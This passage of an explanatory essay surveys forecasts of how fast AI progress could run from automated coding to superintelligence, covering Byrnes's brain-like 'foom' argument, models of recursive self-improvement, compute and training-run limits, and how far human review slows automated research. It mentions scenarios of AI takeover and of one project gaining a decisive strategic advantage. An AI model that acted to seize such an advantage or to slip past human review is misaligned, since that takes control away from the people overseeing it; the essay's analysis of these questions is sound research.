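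The next stage is the automated coder, when a company would sooner fire all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives one way to estimate its date from coding uplift, the number of times faster that engineers work with AI. Kokotajlo guessed that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would need an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to rise from 1 to 19, which would take 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and give a date of May 2028.

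The first number is the weakest. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, while a METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low. After weighing everything, the three forecasters also disagreed about when the automated coder would arrive, with August medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.

Even if code were free, every experiment would still require computing power. People would still choose the experiments and interpret the results, a skill the project calls research taste. An AI with better taste learns more from the same chips. When it matches the best human researchers, it becomes a superhuman AI researcher, and the company would rather keep it than the best human team in the world. In November, all the forecasters expected this to happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. Their simple extrapolations gave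 dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

In the last stage, AIs do all the research on their own successors. The project's next main milestone is AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every thinking task. After that comes superintelligence, which the project defines as AI whose lead over the best people is twice the best people's lead over a typical professional. In November, the forecasters gave the expert-level milestone a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. If it came around then and superintelligence took most of another year, the transition from the partial automation of November 2026 to superintelligence would take about two years.

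Since August 2026, the forecasters' model has included the need to train a new AI before most software improvements take effect, which lowered the estimated chance of a very fast takeoff. The AI that Yudkowsky imagined in 2008 could improve without this step. A language model that needs even a week of training for each round of improvement could not complete a round in a day.

These forecasts deserve caution because they change quickly. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that METR's evidence concerned only the automation of AI research. Many people who expect a longer takeoff think the delay will come after AI research is automated, when AI has to collect data in other fields, and measurements made inside Anthropic cannot show whether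 they are right.

ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, used a variant of the model that separates research tasks that are easy to check from the judgement of whether a measured gain is useful in the real world. The variant's forecast depends on how quickly that judgement improves, which nobody has measured. If it improves as quickly as the rest of research taste, expert-level AI arrives in June 2027. If it improves a sixth as fast, the date moves back twenty months, to February 2029.

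Christiano has moved towards the faster end of this view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reported that Christiano now expected very rapid progress very soon, thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months, and wanted developers to pause. This is consistent with a continuous takeoff, because by November 2026 AI was already changing how its makers worked, and the early doublings he had talked about in 2021 seemed to have begun.

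### How long forecasters expect takeoff to last

Estimates of takeoff often measure different things. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, Alexander separated several intervals that people tend to confuse, each starting when AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. His median estimate was four years from that point to AI that is clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He argued that AI had gone from worse than a child to expert level within a few years in many domains, and that the distance from expert to genius is smaller, though there is less data to learn from at genius level.

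He expected a longer wait, with a median of ten years, for an AI that could advance technology by a century in a single year, given its own laboratories and factories. He also expected about ten years to pass before AI actually did half of all knowledge work, so superhuman AI would probably arrive before ordinary AI had finished spreading. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggested timing takeoff by progress in physical technology such as batteries and robotics. She suspected that many people who are relaxed about AI risk expect AGI soon but think it will take a very long time to transform the physical world.

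Shane Legg, chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that full AGI might arrive three to six years after minimal AGI. He used "full AGI" to mean AI that can match even the most exceptional human thinking. Superintelligence would come later, so his estimate covers only part of a takeoff.

The best-known expert survey is Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, conducted in 2012 and 2013. Its 170 respondents came from two specialist conferences, a Greek AI association and a list of the most-cited AI researchers. Müller and Bostrom asked them to suppose that machines could do most jobs at least as well as a typical person, then to estimate the chance that machines would greatly surpass every person in most professions within two years of that point, and within thirty. The median answers were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty. The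 most-cited researchers gave medians of 5% and 50%.

AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers a similar question in 2022, and the median answers were 10% and 60%. In its larger 2023 survey, most of the 2,778 respondents thought the chance was about even or higher that, if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times as fast within five years. Both surveys came before AI had measurably sped up its own development.

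| Forecast | Clock starts | Clock stops | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's survey, 2012–2013 | AI can do most jobs as well as a typical person | AI greatly surpasses everyone in most professions | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
| AI Impacts' survey, 2022 | AI does every task better and more cheaply than people | AI is vastly better at all professions | 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 |
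| Davidson, 2023 | AI can do 20% of jobs, by value | AI can do all jobs | About 3 years |
| Legg, December 2025 | Minimal AGI | Full AGI | 3 to 6 years |
| Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 |
| Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, June 2026 | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | AI beats top geniuses in 90% of fields | 25% under 1 year, 50% under 4, 75% under 10 |
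| The same | The same | AI could advance technology by a century in a year | 25% under 2 years, 50% under 10, 75% under 50 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI speeds up AI research 1.7 times | AI matches top experts at nearly everything | 35–65% before 2028 |

The estimates differ partly because they use different start and end points. Lifland starts counting when AI can write all of a company's code, which may be well before it can do most other office work. The estimate in the last row starts even earlier and ends before superintelligence. But Lifland and Alexander also disagree about how fast AI will improve, and neither has seen a system pass through these stages.

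None of these forecasts gives a separate probability for a takeoff lasting a day or a week. "Within two years" covers a takeoff that lasts an afternoon as well as one that lasts eighteen months. The median respondent in either survey can therefore have given a one-day takeoff at most a 10% chance, and Alexander at most 25%. The actual figures could be far lower, since most of that probability may be for takeoffs lasting many months.

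## The view that foom is still ahead, from a new kind of AI

Steven Byrnes doesn't think language models, or anything close to them, will lead to superintelligence, though most forecasts of a takeoff lasting years assume they will. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the fullest recent defence of foom, he argues that a small group will discover a different kind of AI, modelled on how the brain learns. He expects it to run on cheap hardware and go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence in two years at most. If he is right, the fairly smooth progress of recent years comes from a different technology than the one that will lead to superintelligence. In June 2025 he guessed that the new kind of AI was probably 5 to 25 years away.

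### The brain as proof

Byrnes thinks language models lack what he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". His evidence that one exists is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and he regards it as a single learning method that starts out almost blank. The design of the whole brain has to fit in a fairly small genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and humans. Yet this one design enabled people to invent farming, science and rockets. There are dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but nobody has turned one into a program that can do what people do.

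Byrnes therefore thinks the work of adapting AI to each new job will disappear. This is more radical than the view of most people who believe in AGI, who expect AIs to take over that work. An ordinary person can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, without a research project, and Byrnes thinks an AGI with the right learning method would do the same.

The cortex shows that a general learning method exists, but language models may already have much of it. One commenter quoted the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who wrote that machine-learning models "have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter added that several designs quite unlike the transformer perform about as well, which suggests that most of the gains come from scale. Another commenter, who had built models of the basal ganglia (structures deep in the brain that help select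 actions), suspected that the cortex and the transformer do roughly the same kind of thing, and that language models lack an equivalent of the deeper structures. If so, AGI would be a language model with extra parts, which developers could add one at a time.

### One graphics card and thirty years of work

Byrnes guesses that about one gaming graphics card will be enough to run an AGI with human ability and speed, and even to train it from scratch. He expects training to take a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, so the AGI would take about 2 × 10²². Ten H100s, a type of Nvidia chip common in data centres, can do about 10¹⁶ calculations a second, so at full speed they would finish in 23 days. Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten chips and to train an AI to adult human level in perhaps a couple of weeks.

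Byrnes doesn't defend the single graphics card in the essay, and one commenter thought it would not have enough memory. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, which at one byte each would fill 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times what a top gaming card holds. Even with a hundredth as many connections and only two bits for each, the AI would need 250 gigabytes, or eight such cards. Ten H100s could hold this smaller version but not the full one, so Byrnes's estimate holds only if an AI needs far less memory than a simple count of the brain's connections suggests.

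Once the new method does anything impressive, he expects that reaching superintelligence will take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, which ten people could do in three years or less. By his account, language models in the AI 2027 scenario cross the same gap with millions of person-years of research.

Byrnes expects so little work because of how the two kinds of AI learn. Language models imitate human writing, which quickly gives them useful skills but, he thinks, leaves them near the limit of what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Most of the difficulty would therefore come before the AI did anything impressive. After that, its makers could give it more neurons, run it faster and copy it. If they got stuck, they could turn to some 100,000 papers on details of the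 brain, which he expects to become much more useful once people understand the basic method.

The resulting takeoff lasts between zero and two years. At the fastest, an AI might become clearly relevant to AGI and then superintelligent during a single training run, perhaps within the same week. Byrnes thinks developers could slow the takeoff by months at best, and only if one group had a large lead and kept its method secret.

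Go offers some support for the short end. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the most detailed reply to Byrnes, looked at a training run of AlphaGo Zero, an earlier self-taught program. In about a day, between hours 15 and 40, it went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to slightly better than the best. Greenblatt warned that timings within a single run can make progress look faster than it is, and that the final version was larger and seems to have needed more computation to make the same improvement.

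Go is also an unusually easy subject to learn this way, because a program can play any number of games and the winner is always clear. Another commenter pointed out that an AI learning about the outside world has to wait for the results of its experiments. Byrnes replied that a superintelligence doesn't need to know everything at the start, as long as it can work things out. It might know nothing about cryptocurrency, spend a day reading and trying out the code, and then understand the subject better than any expert. This is a good answer for subjects that an AI can learn from a computer, but not for those that require slow physical experiments.

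### A jump without self-improvement

In 2008 Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump mainly because of recursive self-improvement, but Byrnes expects one even if people do all the work of improving AI. He expects the difficulty in Bostrom's ratio, which divides the effort going into AI by the difficulty of improving it, to be low, rather than the effort to grow rapidly. He argues that by the time an AI is excellent at AI research, the same ability will have made it excellent at nearly everything else, and "we're already after the critical and controversial part". Recursive self-improvement might follow, but it would only shorten the end of an already short takeoff.

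Byrnes therefore doesn't need to show that a feedback loop will run away, which was a weak point in Yudkowsky's argument. He relies instead on his estimate of 30 person-years, but nobody can measure how much work it takes to improve a method that nobody has found.

Byrnes also expects the takeoff to be local, even though the hardware would be cheap enough for tens of thousands of groups to use the method once they knew it. He expects the first AI to reach superintelligence to have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all others. Within a few months, a project might go from almost no results to the equivalent of a million sped-up copies of John von Neumann. He doesn't expect the developers to release a product first, because they wouldn't need the revenue to buy chips and their engineers would achieve more by improving the AI than by preparing it for customers.

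### Would it really arrive without warning?

Christiano's followers might say that if such a powerful method existed, somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that could have happened years earlier, but he lists a few exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproven after more than 160 years when he wrote in 2025. It was not proved until November 2026, with help from AI. The hypothesis is a better comparison than suitcases because people have worked hard on it, as they have on finding the brain's method. But if decades of research have failed to find that method, it is harder to believe that the remaining work will take only 30 person-years.

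Language models might also reach superintelligence first, or discover the new method themselves. Byrnes doubts both, and adds that he might not care who makes the discovery because he is worried about what happens afterwards. That is reasonable when discussing the danger, but who makes the discovery affects how long the takeoff lasts. Language models able to invent a new kind of AI would already have transformed AI research, so the takeoff would have begun before the new method appeared.

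Greenblatt's main objection in his reply to *Foom & Doom 1* was, like Christiano's, that a weaker version of the new kind of AI would come first. It might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain to match top experts, and companies would run it on their largest clusters. He expected someone to automate large parts of AI research this way more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He pointed out that language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, but still took years to develop.

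He also thought developers could combine a brain-like method with language models, or train it on human writing, to get useful results sooner. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which Alice asks Bob what he means when he says something she doesn't understand. If a device in her brain made her repeat his words instead, she would learn less. Greenblatt replied that people do learn from one another, and that developers only have to find *some* way to use human data, whether or not the brain uses it that way. For example, DeepMind's first AlphaGo started from human games, and AlphaGo Zero, which used none, came later.

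Another commenter argued that evolution works by small steps, so the brain's method should consist of parts that are each useful alone. If there were twenty such parts, researchers might find a few, build a modest AGI and then need a long time to find the rest. Byrnes replied that an unfinished version might well work, but nobody would be impressed until it did something that language models couldn't already do better and more cheaply. A third person compared this to copying a steam engine piece by piece, which may not run until the last piece is in place.

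Byrnes's reply implies that as language models improve, a rival method has to become more capable before anyone notices it, so less work remains between that point and superintelligence. The takeoff he predicts gets shorter, but partly because it is measured from a later starting point. The jump from the best AI already in use would also be smaller.

Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance to the basement scenario, in which a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI. He gave about a 10% chance to a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AI could fully automate AI research. He estimated that takeoff would take more like six months to a few years. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*,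 he debated whether human-level AIs could lead to tens of billions of superintelligences within about a year. Any jump that fast would come from AIs doing AI research, a process Byrnes considers unnecessary.

### The July 2026 addition

In July 2026 Byrnes added a note to the part of his essay about what could slow progress down. He wrote that it is somewhat misleading to think, as many people do, that a long series of small discoveries made language models many orders of magnitude more efficient. If every kind of AI developed that way, brain-like AI would take years to mature. But to the extent that the account is true, Byrnes wrote, it is because language models rely so heavily on data and computing power, which brain-like AI would not.

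The note refers to his February 2026 post on large language models (LLMs), *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws on experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). Better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, according to an earlier estimate. Gundlach and his colleagues removed the main innovations from small models to test their effect, and could account for a gain of less than 10 times. Byrnes concluded that the transformer had been a major advance, but that later changes to the basic learning method had probably added less than another factor of 10 since 2018.

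As a check, he looked at how much cheaper it has become to match GPT-2. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training it in 2019, while a recent program called nanochat reaches the same level for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggested this breakdown, which he had not checked in detail:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning methods | 5 |
| Fitting the program to the hardware | 2.5 |
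| Better training data | 8 |
| All four multiplied | 600 |

Other estimates of algorithmic progress are far higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* forecasts that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability will fall about 20-fold in the next year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold. But this forecast covers abilities that some model already has, and developers trying to match them can train on the output of stronger models. Byrnes could therefore be right about learning methods even if the high estimate is correct.

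Byrnes admitted that the history of language models is weak evidence about a different kind of AI. That history also includes an awkward example for him, the transformer. It was a new and much better method, but its advantage over the previous one grew with the size of the model, and getting from the first large language models to GPT-4 took about five years. Byrnes attributes the delay to the need to build huge data centres and train thousands of experts, and thinks a brain-like AI would need neither. The addition therefore helps his case only if he is right about how little computing power the new method needs.

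### What language models have done since

Byrnes predicted in 2025 that language models would remain a "mundane productivity enhancer", like Google or a code editor, and would never become autonomous researchers. That prediction no longer holds in mathematics. A commenter on his essay who worked with mathematics complained that OpenAI's o3 model produced a faulty proof over 95% of the time when the problem wasn't trivial. About a year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 settled the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomials that dates from 1939. One mathematician told Fortune (2026) that people could check the result, but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story" about it.

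AI has also done research that no editing software can do, working on open problems for days at a time. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a system that proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. The system completed the proof on the third day, and a proof-checking program accepted every step. Its developers then gave it related problems, and while working on those it improved the original result twice.

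The results also count against Byrnes's idea that imitation keeps language models close to existing human knowledge, since nobody had written these proofs before. In the summer of 2026 he argued that such proofs mostly use concepts mathematicians already have. Human mathematicians built whole new fields over two centuries, and he saw nothing comparable from language models. Noam Brown of OpenAI accepted a similar limit. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes him as saying that the company's Astra model "isn't building new branches of mathematics".

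Byrnes's favourite test is also still unresolved. He wrote that AI was nowhere near being able to write a business plan, found a company and raise its revenue to $1 billion a year without human help. In reply to a commenter, he said language models would still be unable to do this 25 years later. Someone else objected that almost no human could pass, and Byrnes replied that he meant the test as an example of how far AI still had to go, not as a definition of AGI. Success in mathematics doesn't show that AI could pass, because a computer can check a proof at once, while building a company takes years of decisions whose results are slow to appear.

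In the summer of 2026 he still believed that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models never will. But he found it hard to predict specifically what future models would be unable to do, so it is unclear which achievement short of superintelligence would prove him wrong.

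## Does self-improvement speed up or run down?

Byrnes's takeoff could happen without recursive self-improvement, but Yudkowsky's foom and most forecasts of a two-year takeoff depend on it. When AI improves AI, each round produces better researchers for the next. It also uses up the easiest discoveries, so the next round has harder problems. Progress speeds up if the researchers improve faster than the problems get harder, and slows down if they don't.

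### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort going into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, points out that the rate of improvement equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance by definition. Bostrom's argument is about how he expected each of the two to change.

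Bostrom expected the effort put into improving AI to rise when it reached human level, because success would attract money and staff. Effort would rise faster after the "crossover", the point at which the system's own work drives most of its improvement. If effort is then proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, stays the same, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster still. Bostrom thought it might fall, because a project could buy more computers, find the one insight it lacked, or let its AI read the whole Internet. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he could not exclude a slow one.

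Most organisations are far from the crossover, as Engelbart's team was. In the guide's example, if Google made its search engine 10% faster and its staff spent 0.5% of their working time on searches, they would make the next improvement only 0.05% faster.

One member of the reading group asked why an AI that reads very fast would not have read most of the Internet before reaching human level. Developers did train language models on much of the web while the models were still far below human level, so an AI that reaches human level can no longer make a sudden gain by reading it.

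### What r measures

Newer models replace Bostrom's two quantities with ones that researchers can try to estimate. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, set out the usual version. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. It also includes Eric Horvitz, who chaired AAAI's sceptical panel in 2008 and 2009. Their equation is

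dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The number λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, some of them duplicate one another's work.

Once AI does all the research, E depends on A. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E is proportional to A and the equation becomes

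dA/dt = cA^(1+e), where e = λ − β.

This belongs to the same family of curves as Yudkowsky's 2008 equations. The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β, which is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, e is positive and progress speeds up. If r is below 1, software keeps improving, but at a falling percentage rate.

### A runaway in two years or in a day

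Chan and colleagues used λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so e is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

The growth rate is g = cA^e, and it rises at the rate e × g². This means that 1/g falls in a straight line. It reaches zero, and growth becomes infinite, after a time

T = 1/(e × g₀),

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. For a runaway in two years, g₀ has to be 1/(0.39 × 2) = 1.28 a year. Software growing steadily at that rate would improve 3.6-fold a year, or double every six and a half months. For a runaway in one day, g₀ has to be 1/0.39 = 2.56 a day. That is a 13-fold improvement every day, or a doubling every six and a half hours.

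Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collected the first four measured rates below. Chan and colleagues used the fifth.

| What improved | Improvement a year | Time to runaway if e is 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model training, counting only changes that help equally at any scale | 1.1-fold | Nearly 30 years |
| Efficiency of training image-recognition programs | 2.5-fold | 2.8 years |
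| Efficiency of training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 2.6 years |
| Efficiency of running language models at a fixed score on a science test | 3.2-fold | 2.2 years |
| Efficiency of training, recent estimate | 6.3-fold | 1.4 years |

All but the first of these rates lead to a runaway in one to three years, and none produces one in anything close to a day. The price of running a language model at a given level of ability has fallen faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, partly because of better chips. But even a 900-fold fall per year is less than 2% a day, which would give a runaway in about four and a half months.

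Chan and colleagues calculated that the pace of progress could rise tenfold within about 17 months of full automation. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The formula for T gives the same figure. The pace has risen tenfold when 1/g has fallen to a tenth of its starting value, which happens after nine-tenths of the time it takes for the pace to become infinite. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, found that this takes 19 months if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and nine-tenths of 19 is about 17. The table gives a slightly shorter time because it treats 4.5 months as the doubling time at the start, and growth speeds up even during the first doubling.

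As in Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation, a two-year runaway would look like a one-day foom if we timed only its last day. But by then the software would already be about 22 million times as good as when the runaway began.

A one-day runaway from the start of automation would need research to begin about 500 times as fast as the recent training estimate. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of roughly 20 million researchers, if expert-level AI takes no more computing power to run than today's models. A leading company employs a few thousand people. If 5,000 researchers became 20 million overnight, research would go 4,000 times as fast with a λ of 1, or 63 times as fast with a λ of 0.5. The equation therefore allows a one-day runaway if the whole workforce arrives at once and needs only time to think.

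The model fails at the point where it reaches infinity, because researchers have to solve some problems one after another and chips have limited speed. Li and colleagues recall that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of world population. Their curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the world's population is a little over eight billion.

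### How well researchers know r

Most of the estimates compare growth in research effort with improvement in software. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) measured effort by the number of published papers. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden made an estimate in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, and Ege Erdil and colleagues made one from the history of computer chess.

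| Estimate | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Ho and Whitfill, reinforcement learning | 1.2 | 0.4–2.7 |
| Davidson and Houlden, computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli, efficiency of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.5 |
| Erdil and colleagues, computer chess | 0.83 | 0.5–1.1 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only one of the ranges is entirely above it. The data are also poor. The transformer's designers borrowed one of its important features, residual connections, from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the work behind language models. Computing power grew quickly over the same period, and some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from larger computers, which would make the true r lower than estimated. But most estimates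 leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make it higher.

The model also includes the number of researchers but not their ability. Ho and Whitfill say that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably have little effect on the world. Ord points out that this omission makes the model something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

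Even if we knew r reliably, we could not calculate from it how long a runaway would take. From steady past growth, we can estimate only the ratio of λ to β, but the speed of a runaway depends on the difference between them. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, e falls from 0.39 to 0.28, and a runaway that would have taken 17 months takes 23. If λ is 0.5, it takes almost four years.

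### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. In a software-driven intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers multiplies while the number of chips stays the same.

Ho and Whitfill tried to allow for this. They guessed that about two-thirds of an AI company's research spending goes on computing power and one-third on people. In a simple model where extra labour can partly make up for a shortage of chips, increasing labour alone gives only a third of the usual benefit, so every estimate of r falls to a third of its value. Their central values drop from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, which means progress runs down.

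A loop that runs down can still speed up progress for a while. Suppose full automation immediately makes software research ten times as fast as in the last row of the table of measured rates, but e is −0.39. The first two years would then bring almost four years' worth of progress at the old pace, with more than half of it in the first six months.

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson looked at a stricter limit, using a standard economic formula in which a number called ρ measures how easily one input can replace another. With ρ at −0.2, an unlimited supply of "superintelligent God-like AIs" would speed up software progress only about 30-fold (exactly 2⁵, or 32, if both inputs have equal weight). At 30 times the recent pace, software would double every four and a half days. Twenty-four doublings would take about 110 days, which is too slow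 for a one-day takeoff but well within two years.

But the limit is very sensitive to ρ. With ρ at −0.1, it is about 1,000-fold, enough for a one-day runaway. A commenter objected that the ratio of researchers to computing power has varied enormously, and that if the formula were right, one of the two would already have become a hard bottleneck. Davidson found this fairly convincing and moved his estimate of ρ closer to zero, though he thought the objection was weaker if the scarce input is experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs.

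The size of useful experiments may matter most. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve this. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also let companies train more capable models, which then need larger experiments.

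AI researchers could get round the problem by learning more from small experiments. People already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and better predictions might reduce the need for large tests. Researchers could also look for improvements that need few experiments or none. Nobody knows how much this would help, partly because some of the best ideas, including the transformer, show most of their advantage only at large scale.

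If self-improvement slows, a company would have time to buy more chips during a two-year takeoff, but not during a one-day takeoff. OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year between 2022 and 2025. At that rate, a company would have 13 times as much computing power after two years, but only 0.4% more after a day.

### Training runs

A leading model can take three months or more to train. If each round of improvement requires training a new model, at most eight rounds fit in two years, and not even one can finish in a day. To achieve twenty-four doublings in eight rounds, each model would have to be eight times as good as the last, but at the recent pace software improves only 1.6-fold in three months. A two-year takeoff is therefore possible on this schedule, but each new model would have to improve on the last by much more than it does now.

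Instead of training a new model, developers can keep improving the same one through further training or better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model's tools and instructions. Ord notes that an AI can redesign its scaffolding in seconds. He expects such quick loops to run out of improvements soon if the underlying model stays the same, because they improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research.

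Developers could also shorten the training runs. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Davidson argued that better algorithms have made training and experiments more efficient and might continue to do so. But cutting a run from three months to one hour requires a 2,160-fold efficiency gain, or about eleven doublings. These would take four years at the recent pace, or five months if research went ten times as fast. Developers also can't use the same gain both to shorten training and to make the model more capable.

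Ord doubts that the time for each round can shrink indefinitely. He thinks a likely course is that growth speeds up as machines replace people in the loop, settles at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally levels off. In October 2026 Li and colleagues confirmed that any fixed delay between making an improvement and benefiting from it rules out infinite growth, although growth still speeds up if r is above 1. With r at 1.39 and a three-month delay, the total number of doublings since the start would eventually grow by about 39% every three months. Progress over two years could be dramatic, but little would happen on any one day until very late.

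### Work that still needs people

The equation assumes that AI does all the research. Companies have not reached that point, but they moved towards it quickly in 2026.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that its AI, Claude, wrote over 80% of the code the company adopted in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

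OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that AI agents put in 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday in mid-August. The company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

These figures measure activity more than progress. AI is best at reaching goals that people have set. In a standard Anthropic test, Claude must speed up the code that trains a small model. Its average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about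 a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

AI is weaker at deciding what to do. At OpenAI, high-level planning is still a minimal share of what the agents write. When agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of cases.

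Under Amdahl's law, the work still done by people limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. A 500-fold speedup would require people to do no more than 0.2% of the work. The Decoder reported that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Requiring one person to read and approve each change would be enough to prevent a one-day takeoff. Over two years, people could keep making a few important decisions and progress could still be very fast.

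The obvious solution is to automate the remaining tasks too. Anthropic now has an AI reviewer check proposed changes to its code. In a test on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the company's website. The reviewer is useful, but relying on it alone would be risky.

Tadepalli's October 2026 paper examines whether AI is taking over tasks fast enough. In its model, AI has to learn new tasks, or the tasks left to people will limit overall progress. It has to get cheaper to run at the same time, or the company will have to spread the same chips over more work.

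Tadepalli used METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, to estimate how fast AI learns new tasks. Tadepalli put the horizon's doubling time at 131 days, and each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. If people now do 74% of the work, as Anthropic's August figure might loosely suggest, their share would fall to 0.2% in a little over two years.

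The paper gives a return of 3.45 for new tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must be above 1 for an explosion. When Tadepalli varied the uncertain inputs, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulated cases, but he warned that this is not the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, which makes an explosion look easier. It also includes only a limited benefit from AI choosing research directions better than the best people do, which makes an explosion look harder. More usefully, efficiency is the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of cases. Knowing its true rate of progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than knowing everything else in the model.

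### Data

Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028, Internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for an AI that is better than they are.

In mathematics and programming, developers have found a way to train models despite a shortage of human data. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a computer checks the answers, and the model learns from those that worked. Much of AI research suits this method, because an AI can change some code and measure whether the new version trains faster. The shortage therefore need not stop even a very fast loop of AI improving AI.

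It is a bigger obstacle to superintelligence, because in fields such as biology an AI has to wait for the results of physical experiments. The AI could not collect years of new observations in a day, but in two years it could run many rounds of experiments that each take days or weeks. Ord adds that unlimited computing power might not be enough in subjects where no program can judge the quality of an answer.

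### Whether anyone could tell in time

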